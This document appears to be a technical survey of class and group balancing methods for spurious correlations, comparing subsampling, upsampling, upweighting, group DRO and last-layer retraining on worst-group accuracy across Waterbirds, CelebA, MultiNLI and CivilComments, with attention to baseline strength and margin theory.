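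The effect would be stronger if scoring used the finer groups. After class balancing, 78% of comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 75% for White people, 74% for LGBTQ people and only 44% for Christians. If a model flagged most comments about Black people, the minimum over sixteen groups would reflect that failure, while a merged group would average it with better results for other identities.

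Idrissi and colleagues write that they consider the merged version "to train gDRO", but it is unclear which groups they used to score the models. Both LaBonte and colleagues and Hill and colleagues list them among the users of the four-group version.

Neither the identity clue nor finer scoring can explain why class upsampling reached 67.5%, because it gives the model the same proportions as class subsampling, down to each identity, and both methods were evaluated on the same test. The difference must come from training. The search over settings may be part of it, since class upsampling's five best settings scored between 52.6% and 68.3%. The lowest of these is close to the poor results of class subsampling, whose five best settings all scored between 49.2% and 51.2%.

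LaBonte and colleagues dispute the advice against class subsampling. They found that subsampling hurts if the larger class contains a small group, as in Waterbirds, and can help otherwise. The merged CivilComments has no such group, so by their rule subsampling should have helped there, and the 51.2% remains unexplained. The accuracy for each group would at least show whether the model missed toxic comments or flagged harmless ones, but Idrissi and colleagues report only the lowest.

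### Balancing when nobody knows the attributes

The 2021 comparison used attribute labels to choose every method's settings. Yang and colleagues (2023) also tested the harder case, with no attribute labels in training or validation. They tried 16 random settings per method, chose the one with the highest accuracy on its *worst class*, and repeated it with three random seeds.

The table shows worst-group accuracy (WGA) in percent for the most relevant methods. Classifier retraining refits only the final layer, as deep feature reweighting (DFR) does, and here it uses class-balanced data.

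| Method, without attribute labels | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.6 | 69.1 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 59.9 |
| Class upsampling | 74.1 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 61.0 | 64.3 |
| Class upweighting | 69.6 | 71.9 | 64.2 | 59.3 | 63.6 |
| Class upweighting, square root | 66.9 | 71.0 | 63.8 | 68.6 | 64.2 |
| Group DRO on classes | 68.3 | 73.1 | 64.1 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
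| Just Train Twice | 48.3 | 71.2 | 65.1 | 51.0 | 60.1 |
| Classifier retraining | 69.6 | 76.3 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 66.1 |
| DFR | 73.7 | 89.0 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 66.2 |

On CelebA, class upsampling gained 16.5 points over ERM and had the highest score of all 17 methods in the paper's main table. It gained only 0.9 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on MultiNLI, both less than the variation between runs. Someone who tested only on CelebA could easily conclude that class upsampling fixes reliance on gender, when it only corrects class proportions.

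In the 2021 study, class upsampling beat ERM on CelebA by only 3.2 points, 82.9% to 79.7%. The gain is larger here because ERM scored much lower, at 57.6%, while class upsampling dropped less, to 74.1%. ERM did better in the 2021 study partly because attribute labels guided the choice of settings.

Just Train Twice does badly without attribute labels for validation, scoring 9 points below ERM on CelebA and 12 below on CivilComments. Its two extra hyperparameters control how many errors the first model makes and how heavily those errors are weighted when training the second. Worst-class accuracy is a poor guide to how these choices affect group accuracy.

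CivilComments is again the exception, since full class balancing during training lowered WGA. With class upweighting, WGA was 63.2% with no correction, 68.6% with the square root of the usual weights and 59.3% with the full weights. Using the square root in theory removes half of the class term from the log odds. A shifting threshold would produce this pattern, because the model would at first find more of the toxic comments, which are the worst group, but would eventually flag so many harmless comments about some identity that those became the worst group instead.

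Overshooting could also explain why class subsampling failed in 2021. But classifier retraining also balances the classes fully, and it reached 67.8%. Overshooting can therefore be only part of the explanation, and its size seems to depend on which part of the network is trained on balanced data.

### Baselines in recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still compare new methods with balancing, but they often balance groups, which requires attribute labels. *ProME* (2026), which trains without group labels, includes group upsampling and group DRO among its baselines, and Octadion and colleagues use balanced subsampling to fit a new final layer. These comparisons show whether a method does better than one that uses group labels, but not how much of its gain would have come from balancing the classes.

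Park and colleagues describe their resampling baseline as a technique for class imbalance and report that it scores 87.4% on CelebA. They took that score from Yang and colleagues, who got 74.1% when the same method could balance only the classes, so the 87.4% almost certainly comes from balancing groups rather than classes.

Baselines also vary in strength between papers. Park and colleagues' new method beats resampling by 13.5 points on Waterbirds, 4.5 on MultiNLI, 4.0 on CelebA and 0.7 on CivilComments. Their resampling baseline scored 77.7% on Waterbirds, whereas Idrissi and colleagues got 87.6% from group upsampling in 2021. Against that score, the new method's lead on Waterbirds would shrink from 13.5 points to 3.6.

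The comparisons also disagree about Just Train Twice, but in the opposite direction. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* lists it at 81.5% on CelebA and ERM at 47.7%, a gain of 34 points. In the 2021 comparison, it was 4 points below ERM. Most of this discrepancy comes from ERM, whose scores differ by 32 points, while those of Just Train Twice differ by 6.

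#### Above the ceiling on Waterbirds

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used an image-text model to steer a network's attention towards the bird. On the standard Waterbirds, this method had a worst-group accuracy of 84.4%, compared with 89.3% for simple upweighting of small groups, 87.2% for group DRO and 86.4% for Just Train Twice.

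They also trained an ordinary network on the birds alone, with the backgrounds removed, to estimate the highest score a model can reach if it ignores the background. This network scored 85.6%. Several methods trained on images with backgrounds scored higher, and Liu and colleagues suspect that these methods overfit the benchmark.

Class imbalance is another possible reason. Removing the backgrounds still leaves 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, so the ordinary network should predict "landbird" too often and miss some waterbirds. Group upweighting corrects for both this imbalance and the link between birds and backgrounds, so it could pass 85.6% without any overfitting. The accuracy of a class-balanced network trained on the birds alone would be a fairer ceiling.

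Liu and colleagues ran the same methods on the 100% version of Waterbirds, where each class has only one group in training, so group upweighting amounts to class upweighting. It raised WGA from 46.4% to 56.4%, although the 46.4% figure varied by about 7 points between runs. The network without backgrounds scored 83.0% and the new method 79.7%. Balancing classes may therefore add around 10 points even when the background predicts the class perfectly in training, but it leaves most of the gap to the network without backgrounds. The new method lost to simple upweighting on the standard version but leads it by 23 points here.

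#### A method with class balancing built in

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* proposes POTER, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble a small reference set from the rare groups and rescales the weights so that each class has the same total. POTER reached 90.9% on Waterbirds, 90.4% on CelebA and 71.0% on CivilComments, but the paper has no baseline that only equalizes the classes.

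On Waterbirds, the paper also replaced POTER's resemblance measure with a simpler one, the distance to the nearest reference images. Multiplying the reported average weights by the group sizes shows that both versions give each class roughly half of the total weight. Within the classes, the weights differ. Landbirds on water get about 24% of the total under POTER and about 5% under the simpler measure. WGA was 90.9% with POTER and 76.7% with the simpler measure, so class balance cannot explain the 14-point difference. The paper reports no such experiment on CelebA, where class balancing is a much stronger competitor.

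For CivilComments, the paper attributes much of the difficulty to the shortage of toxic comments. Its evidence comes from automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which retrains the final layer with equal class weights and extra weight on examples that the first model got wrong. With clean labels, AFR scored 66.2% and POTER 71.0%. When the training labels contained random errors, the AFR settings chosen by validation put almost no extra weight on misclassified examples, which left little more than class balancing. AFR then scored 65.4% and POTER 64.2% with 20% of the labels wrong, and 63.3% and 63.1% with 30% wrong.

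## Why do subsampling, upsampling and upweighting give different results?

Class subsampling and class upsampling both show a model equal amounts of each class, yet their worst-group accuracy on CivilComments differed by 16 points in the 2021 comparison. These two methods and upweighting all minimize the same loss on average. They differ in practice because the weights hardly matter once a network fits every training example, but the choice of training examples still matters.

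### One target, three training sets

Suppose the aim on CelebA is to count both classes equally. The loss to minimize is then

$$L_{\text{bal}}(\theta) = \tfrac12\,L_{\text{blond}}(\theta) + \tfrac12\,L_{\text{not}}(\theta)$$

Upsampling picks either class with equal probability and then draws a random face from it, so the expected loss of each draw is $L_{\text{bal}}$. Upweighting multiplies the loss on each blond face by the class ratio, 5.71, which gives the 24,267 blond faces the same total weight as the 138,503 non-blond faces. Subsampling keeps all the blond faces and a random 24,267 of the non-blond faces. For any fixed parameters θ, the expected average loss on the selected non-blond faces is $L_{\text{not}}$.

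But the parameters change during training, adapting to the particular faces selected. LaBonte and colleagues mention a proof that subsampling and upsampling groups lead to the same solution, but it assumes access to the full data distribution. With a finite dataset, the methods train a network on quite different data. The table assumes that one pass of upsampling has as many draws as CelebA has training faces.

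| Method | Different faces available | Appearances of each blond face per pass | Appearances of each other face per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 162,770 | 1 | 1 |
| Class subsampling | 48,534 | 1 | 1 for 17.5% of them, 0 for the rest |
| Class upsampling | 162,770 | 3.4 on average | 0.6 on average |
| Class upweighting | 162,770 | 1, with weight 5.7 | 1 |

### Why weights fade during training

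A small model can't classify every training example correctly, and the weights influence which ones it gets wrong. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, point out that this trade-off disappears when a network can classify them all correctly.

Logistic regression, which is also what the final layer of a two-class network does, allows a more exact argument. Let *w* be the classifier's vector of coefficients and *m* an example's margin, its distance from the decision boundary on the correct side. When ‖*w*‖*m* is large, the loss on that example is close to $e^{-\lVert w\rVert m}$. Multiplying the loss by a weight *c* gives

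$$c\,e^{-\lVert w\rVert m} = e^{-\lVert w\rVert\left(m-\frac{\log c}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)}$$

The weight therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by (log *c*)/‖*w*‖. For CelebA's class ratio, log *c* is 1.74, so the shift is 1.74 when ‖*w*‖ is 1 and 0.017 when ‖*w*‖ is 100. If a straight boundary can separate the classes perfectly, making *w* longer always lowers the loss. Without regularization, ‖*w*‖ then keeps growing, and the effect of the weights shrinks towards zero.

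Soudry and colleagues had already proved that, as this process continues, the classifier approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one whose distance to the nearest training examples is as large as possible. Only those nearest examples determine the boundary's position, so weighting or repeating examples does not change it. Subsampling can move the boundary, because it may discard some of the nearest examples.

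Byrd and Lipton tested whether real networks behave the same way by training them to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and 17 class weightings from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled "dog", but after 1,000 epochs they found no clear relationship. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. Each weighting's prediction was a majority vote over nine runs, which tends to raise the first figure. The effect of weighting also faded in BERT fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases.

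Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later formally analyzed how the effect of the weights fades. This fading depends on the model being able to fit all the training data. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies models that have too few parameters to do so, such as a network where only the last layer is trained. In these models, the choice of weights still matters.

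Weights also affect the order in which a network learns, even when they do not change its final state. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With ordinary training, it separated the two common digits by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other at step 183. With class weights, it improved on all of them together by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both methods reach the same final state, but suitable weights make the network learn every distinction at the same speed. Stopping early can therefore preserve a benefit that longer training would remove.

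### Counting the exceptions

The margin argument explains why weights stop helping, but not why the final boundary would favor a misleading attribute. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) addresses that question. In its experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA, making models larger than necessary to fit all the training data could raise error on small groups even as average error fell. The effect depended on how much the large groups outnumbered the small ones and how clearly the input revealed the spurious attribute.

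One explanation, worked out for a linear model, is that training favors solutions that memorize fewer examples. A network that relies on the background in Waterbirds has to memorize the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. A network that relies on the bird has to memorize the images in which the bird is hard to recognize. For illustration, suppose these hard images make up 8% of every group.

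| Training set | Images | Exceptions when relying on the background | Exceptions when relying on the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, with or without weights | 4,795 | 240 | 384 |
| After class subsampling | 2,226 | 112 | 178 |
| After group subsampling | 224 | 112 | 18 |

On the full set, a network that relies on the background has fewer images to memorize than one that relies on the bird. Upweighting the rare groups doesn't change that, because the network still has to memorize the same 240 images. Class subsampling doesn't change it either, because the proportions of the backgrounds within each class stay the same. Only group subsampling leaves fewer images to memorize when the network relies on the bird, because the background is now wrong for half of the images. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues likewise found that subsampling the large groups gave large models a low error on small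 groups, whereas upweighting the small groups did not.

The count is crude, since some images are harder to memorize than others, but it also explains why upweighting can work for a small model. A small model cannot memorize the exceptions, so it has to rely on the feature with the lower weighted error. With equal group weights, predicting from the background has a weighted error of 50%.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces memorized examples to a small share of a network's neurons. Interfering with those neurons substantially lowered accuracy on the rare groups but barely changed it on the common ones.

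### When does discarding data lower the error?

Subsampling can improve worst-group error even though discarding data normally makes a classifier worse, and standard learning theory doesn't explain why. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) attribute the improvement to the tails of the data, meaning the rare examples that lie far from their group's average.

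They first considered two classes that differ only in size and in their average value on a single feature. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the two nearest examples of opposite classes. Let $M_n$ be the farthest that any of *n* examples strays from its class average towards the other class. With *p* examples in the large class and *m* in the small one, the boundary is off-center by

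$$\tfrac12\,(M_p - M_m)$$

For a normal distribution, $M_n$ keeps growing with *n*, roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations. With CelebA's class sizes, it would typically be about 4.3 standard deviations for the large class and 3.9 for the small one, so the boundary would move 0.2 standard deviations towards the blond faces. Subsampling makes the two values equal on average, which centers the boundary. For a uniform distribution, which has a hard limit, $M_n$ is close to that limit for both classes, so subsampling has almost nothing to correct. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved both results and showed that in the uniform case, training on all the data is sometimes better than subsampling.

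For groups, picture each one as a round cloud of points, with the two groups of a class side by side. Their averages are 2‖ψ‖ apart along the spurious feature. The large group's cloud is wider because it contains more extreme points. Subsampling lowers the worst-group error, with high probability, if approximately

$$M_p - M_m \ge 2\lVert\psi\rVert$$

Under this condition, the small group's cloud fits entirely inside the large group's cloud, so the small group has no influence on the boundary. Subsampling shrinks the large group's cloud until both groups affect the boundary.

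The theorems rest on the strong assumptions that the classifier is linear and has reached the maximum margin, that the training data are separable, and that all groups have the same symmetric shape. The paper's summary attributes the effect to "heavy tails", but its theorems cover normal and similar distributions, which the paper calls light-tailed. It does not analyze truly heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto.

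The errors are also far smaller than those on the benchmarks. Two normally distributed classes of CelebA's sizes are separable on one feature only if their means are more than eight standard deviations apart. At a distance of 8.4, the shift of 0.2 raises the error on the small class from about 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100,000, whereas networks on CelebA misclassify tens of percent of blond men.

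The group condition is also hard to meet. For two normally distributed groups the size of Waterbirds' landbird groups, $M_p - M_m$ is about 0.9 standard deviations, so land and water backgrounds would have to be closer together than this in the network's features. But the condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a smaller difference in width still tilts the boundary towards the spurious feature.

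Chaudhuri and colleagues also retrained the last layer of a network on group-balanced subsamples. WGA rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were similar when they used only the four combinations of features that varied most. The groups' features did have tails, but they did not test upweighting on the same features, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the tails. On CelebA, Seo and Han achieved almost the same improvement by changing only the threshold.

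Two later results count against a simple version of the margin account. Hill and colleagues trained last layers for ten times the usual number of steps, and the layers still had not converged to the maximum-margin solution, so training in practice stops long before the limit that the theorems describe. A group's smallest margin was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations of about 0.3 on Waterbirds, 0.5 on CelebA and nearly zero on CivilComments.

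Groups also differ in how much their features vary. LaBonte and colleagues found that, even after class balancing, the features of the smaller group in each class nearly always varied more along their main direction than those of the larger group. On CelebA and CivilComments, the class with the greater imbalance in spread between its groups also had the larger accuracy gap in all three runs. Small samples tend to exaggerate this measure of spread, so group size may explain part of the difference in spread.

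### Training without regularization

Regularization can keep class weights effective. An L2 penalty, also called weight decay, stops ‖*w*‖ from growing, so the shift of (log *c*)/‖*w*‖ does not vanish. Byrd and Lipton confirmed that L2 regularization restored some of the effect of class weights, whereas dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They found this unsatisfying because it makes the strength of the class correction depend on an apparently unrelated setting.

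To measure how much each balancing method depends on regularization, Idrissi and colleagues repeated their model selection without early stopping and with only the weakest weight decay they had tried. The table gives the resulting drop in WGA, averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Loss of WGA, in points |
|---|---|
| ERM | 9.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 9.9 |
| Class upsampling | 6.5 |
| Class subsampling | 8.5 |
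| Group upsampling | 12.0 |
| Group subsampling | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 10.3 |

The theory predicts the contrast between group upsampling and group subsampling. However, class subsampling lost more than class upsampling, so discarding data alone isn't protective. This is probably because only 5% of the Waterbirds images left after class subsampling have a background that doesn't match the bird, so training still favors memorizing them. The experiment removed early stopping and strong weight decay together, so it doesn't show which matters more.

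The best settings in the main experiment are consistent with this. On Waterbirds, group upsampling did best with the strongest weight decay tested and after only 3 of 360 epochs. Group subsampling did best with a hundredth of that weight decay and after about 175 epochs. By then, the subsampled network had trained on each image of a waterbird on land about 175 times, compared with about 64 times for group upsampling, yet its WGA was slightly higher. Repeating rare images is therefore not enough to cause the problem. Keeping the thousands of images in which the bird matches the background seems to matter more.

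#### Does stopping early amount to subsampling?

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that early-stopped upsampling resembles subsampling because training ends before the model has trained on most of the examples in the large groups. They report that their best group-upsampling model for CelebA stopped after 3 epochs, having trained on only 44% of the majority examples.

Their own formula gives a different result. With 162,770 draws per epoch, half of them from the 138,503 faces without blond hair, training has used 44% of those faces after one epoch and 83% after three. Their table of best settings lists 6.2 epochs for this model, which gives 97%, whereas group subsampling keeps only 2% of those faces. Upsampling with early stopping therefore bears only a slight resemblance to subsampling, and early stopping more likely helps because it ends training before the network has memorized the exceptions.

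### Collapse in long training runs

LaBonte and colleagues used standard settings and no early stopping, instead of the careful tuning behind the 2021 scores. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, an image network with 88 million parameters, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments, until the training loss was close to zero. On CelebA, this took about three times as many steps as usual.

With either class upsampling or class upweighting, WGA on CelebA and CivilComments, the two datasets with the greatest class imbalance, collapsed as training continued, until it was no better than without any balancing. Class subsampling did not cause this collapse. The collapse on CelebA also occurred with two other families of image networks, ResNet and Swin Transformer. Well-chosen early stopping appeared to prevent most of the collapse.

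LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfit the small group within the small class, such as blond men. Over 20 epochs of upsampling, each blond man appears about 67 times but each non-blond face about 12 times. Another possible explanation comes from the margin argument. If the effect of the class weights fades, the threshold for "blond" moves back towards its unbalanced position and WGA returns to the unbalanced level. WGA did return to roughly that level.

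Accuracy on blond women would help distinguish the two explanations, since a drifting threshold should lower it too, while overfitting to blond men should leave it mostly unchanged. Hill and colleagues found that refitting only the last layer on class-balanced data brought a poorly performing upweighted CelebA model back to the level of class subsampling, which is some evidence that the problem is in the final classifier.

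#### Subsampling hurts Waterbirds

Class subsampling, by contrast, worked well on CelebA but had by far the lowest WGA on Waterbirds, because it discards about 70% of the already scarce landbirds on water.

LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. Their mixture method first discards examples from the larger class to reach a chosen ratio, such as 2:1, and then upsamples the smaller class until the classes are balanced. On Waterbirds, a ratio of 2:1 keeps about 111 landbirds on water, compared with 56 under subsampling alone. It draws each waterbird twice as often as each remaining landbird, compared with 3.3 times as often under upsampling alone.

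| Dataset | Best class-balancing method | WGA |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Mixture, 2:1 | 81.1% |
| CelebA | Subsampling | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | Mixture, 3:1 | 77.6% |

The mixture beat all three standard methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments, though its lead over upsampling on Waterbirds was small (81.1% to 79.9%). On CelebA, it reduced the collapse but did not match subsampling. A variant that kept all the data and only partly equalized the classes did worse, so a milder correction alone does not explain the mixture's gains.

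These results partly reverse the 2021 advice against class subsampling. On CelebA, class upsampling does better with careful tuning, but subsampling is the better choice with standard settings and long training.

### Do larger models help?

The 2020 study suggested that larger models rely more on spurious attributes. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Effect of Model Size on Worst-group Generalization*, using ordinary training of ResNet, VGG and BERT models. They found that larger pretrained models did not have this problem, but they did not balance the classes.

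LaBonte and colleagues varied both class balancing and model size, using six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, from 3.4 to 88 million parameters, and five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 to 109 million. With suitable class balancing, larger models generally had higher WGA, by up to 12 points among models that fit all their training data and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing size made little difference or lowered WGA, most severely on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose with size in every case, so it could not be used to detect when WGA failed to improve.

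They also repeated the earlier ResNet experiments with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, increasing model size improved worst-group accuracy much more than it had without balancing. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every model size but did not change the trend with size.

Pretraining may explain part of the disagreement with the 2020 study. A network that already recognizes birds well has fewer unclear images to memorize, so it can rely on the bird with less memorization. This explanation does not fit every result. On Waterbirds and CelebA, WGA kept rising with model size beyond the point where models fit all the training data, but on CivilComments it fell slightly after that point. LaBonte and colleagues do not explain the difference. No size of BERT fit all the MultiNLI training data, so that dataset does not test what happens beyond that point.

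### How a weak baseline inflates a gain

Papers usually present a new method's WGA as a gain over ERM, so a weaker ERM baseline makes the method look better. The baseline can be weak because it has no class balancing, because its balancing method does not suit the dataset, or because training continued after WGA collapsed.

In an influential 2023 paper, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported large improvements in worst-group accuracy from retraining a network's last layer on class-balanced data. Hill and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later pointed out that the original networks had been trained with class upsampling on CelebA and CivilComments, where it lowers worst-group accuracy in long runs. Much of the improvement came from reversing that damage, which a better class-balancing method in the initial training would have avoided.

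Group subsampling shows how much the apparent size of a gain can depend on the baseline. Chaudhuri and colleagues applied it to the last layer alone, while Idrissi and colleagues applied it to the whole network.

| Dataset | Study | ERM | Group subsampling | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Chaudhuri and colleagues | 63% | 88% | 25 points |
| Waterbirds | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 89.1% | 3.6 points |
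| CelebA | Chaudhuri and colleagues | 36% | 83% | 47 points |
| CelebA | Idrissi and colleagues | 79.7% | 85.6% | 5.9 points |

Nearly all of the difference between the studies' gains from subsampling comes from the ERM baseline. The ERM scores differ by 22 points on Waterbirds and 44 on CelebA, while the subsampling scores differ by less than 3 points.

The same uncertainty affects current work. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) proposes a method that finds the examples that break a spurious correlation without using attribute labels, then uses them to rebalance training. On Waterbirds, it reports raising WGA by 23.5 points, from 57.3% with ERM to 80.8%. The gain would be 11.7 points over the 69.1% that Yang and colleagues got from ERM without attribute labels. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from ERM, which is higher than the new method's score, though they used attribute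 labels for validation. A fairer baseline would be the same network with class balancing alone, tuned as carefully as the new method.

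## Does last-layer retraining succeed because of robust features or better balance?

Last-layer retraining keeps a trained network's features and refits only the final linear layer on held-out data. A few minutes of retraining can raise worst-group accuracy by tens of points. Researchers first attributed this gain to the features, arguing that an ordinary network already recognizes birds and hair color well. Later experiments showed that the gain depends mainly on the held-out data being better balanced across groups than the training data. Good features are still necessary, because a new last layer can't use information that the earlier layers have discarded.

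### Deep feature reweighting

The best-known version of last-layer retraining is deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network with ERM on the ordinary, skewed training set and discard its last layer. From the validation set, they keep every example of the smallest group and an equal number from each other group. In CelebA's full validation set, that is 182 faces per group, or 728 in total. They then fit a logistic regression to the network's features for these examples and use it as the new last layer. Because the features outnumber the examples, they add a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

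| Dataset | WGA, ERM | WGA, DFR | WGA, group DRO | Average accuracy, ERM | Average accuracy, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (16 groups) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On every dataset, DFR either beat group DRO or came within 3 points of it, even though DFR needs attribute labels only for the small validation set.

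Kirichenko and colleagues attributed the success of last-layer retraining to features that ERM had already learned. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the usual test images and 93.7% on birds against a plain gray background. A network trained only on gray backgrounds did barely better on the gray test, at 95.5%. A network trained on the 100% version of Waterbirds, where the background always matches the bird, scored only 38.4% on the usual images but still reached 94% on the gray ones. The networks could recognize the birds, so the problem seemed to be how the last layer combined bird and background features.

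#### More than a new threshold

A group-balanced sample also has equal classes, so DFR could in principle work by making the network predict the rare class more often rather than by making it use robust features. Accuracy for each group helps distinguish these explanations. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated DFR on Waterbirds and reported accuracy for all four groups.

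| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |

The two groups with a mismatched background improved and the other two got slightly worse, as one would expect if the network relied less on the background. A lower threshold for "waterbird" would have helped both groups of waterbirds and hurt both groups of landbirds. After conversion to normal quantiles, as in the earlier worked example, the gap between backgrounds shrinks from 1.5 standard deviations to 0.3 among landbirds and from 1.2 to 0.2 among waterbirds.

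The same method had a different effect on skin photographs, where the task is to detect cancer and the misleading attribute is a colored patch that appears only next to harmless spots. Accuracy rose in both malignant groups (from 64% to 86% without a patch and from 65% to 99% with one) and fell in both benign groups (from 94% to 78% and from 100% to 96%). A lower threshold for predicting cancer would produce this pattern, and the training set had 7.5 benign images for every malignant one. Le and colleagues reported the gain for the group that had been worst under ERM, which was 21 points. WGA as usually defined rose by only 13 points, because benign spots without a patch became the worst group.

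### Class balance recovers much of the gain

DFR needs attribute labels for its held-out data. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, asked how much of the gain remains without those labels. Their class-balanced last-layer retraining uses half of the validation set and samples equally from each class, ignoring the groups.

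| Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments (merged) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no retraining | 72.4% | 44.1% | 63.8% | 67.4% |
| Unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Class-balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Group-balanced (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Class-balanced retraining reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy on average, compared with 76% for unbalanced retraining. It recovered all of DFR's gain over the table's ERM scores on Waterbirds, 92% of it on CivilComments, 69% on CelebA and none on MultiNLI, whose classes were already equal. The CivilComments figure fits the group counts, since equalizing the classes there removes nearly all of the group imbalance.

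A second experiment separated class balance from group balance more directly. On CelebA, LaBonte and colleagues started with 92 faces from each group and gradually replaced blond men with blond women, which kept the classes equal and the total the same. WGA was 88.7% with all 92 blond men, 78.2% with 23 and 61.1% with about two. Retraining on equal classes with almost no blond men therefore achieved 17 of the 45 points gained over ERM, and including the blond men added the rest. On CivilComments, WGA stayed between 75% and 76% whatever the share of the worst group. On Waterbirds, retraining on a sample with almost no mismatched backgrounds reduced WGA to 53.5%, 19 points below ERM.

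#### The "free lunch"

LaBonte and colleagues trained a network on 95% of the training set and refitted the last layer on the remaining 5%, with class balancing in both stages. WGA was up to 17 points higher than with class-balanced ERM on the full training set, even though the split used no extra data or labels and the held-out part was as skewed as the rest. They called this a "free lunch" and left the explanation to future work.

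The paper's two detailed tables differ slightly from that headline and from each other. Both show the largest gain on CivilComments, at 18 or 20 points depending on the table. The gain is 7 or 8 points on CelebA and 5 or zero on Waterbirds, while MultiNLI shows a loss of 3 or 4 points.

Holding data out seemed essential. Refitting the last layer on examples that the network had already trained on hardly changed worst-group accuracy on any dataset. On CivilComments, it rose from 60.2% to 61.9%.

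### A hypothesis that failed

In December 2025, Hill and colleagues tested a possible explanation for this contrast between seen and unseen data. Late in training, a network can undergo neural collapse, in which the features of all the training examples in a class converge towards the class average. Large groups dominate that average. If collapse happened on Waterbirds, the "landbird" average would mostly describe landbirds on land, and the last layer would inherit the bias. Held-out examples don't collapse, because the network never trained on them. Gradient descent on their features should then move towards the maximum-margin boundary, which under some conditions is also the best boundary for the worst group.

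Hill and colleagues measured collapse by comparing the spread of features within classes to the spread between class averages:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_A\,\Sigma_R^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance of features within classes, $\Sigma_R$ is the covariance of the class averages and † marks a pseudo-inverse. The quantity is zero under full collapse. For a ResNet-50, the two matrices would need 150 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated the quantity from random vectors, which takes about 2 megabytes.

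The value dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level on all four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. They are similar only in a loose sense, but still far from what the hypothesis needs, which is a value near zero on training data and a much larger one on held-out data.

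The other half of the hypothesis did no better, because retrained layers approach the maximum-margin boundary very slowly. Theory gives little reason to expect faster convergence, since the bound on the remaining distance shrinks like log log *t* / log *t* after *t* steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million reduces the bound by only about a third.

### Varying the group ratio

Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, that retraining helps when the held-out data are better balanced. They defined the group ratio as the size of the smaller group in a class divided by the size of the larger, and set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for the training set and the held-out set. Within each stage, they kept the total amount of data constant and the classes equal in size. For comparison, they trained an ERM network on both sets together, so that both methods used the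 same amount of data.

The lowest ratio, 0.05, is close to that of the Waterbirds training set in both classes. A held-out ratio of 1.0 is DFR.

Last-layer retraining clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set. When its ratio was lower, WGA tended to fall. A network with a retrained last layer also scored much like an ERM network trained entirely at the held-out set's ratio, most strikingly on CivilComments. Similarly, Deng and colleagues saw a large loss when they retrained a group DRO network on skewed data.

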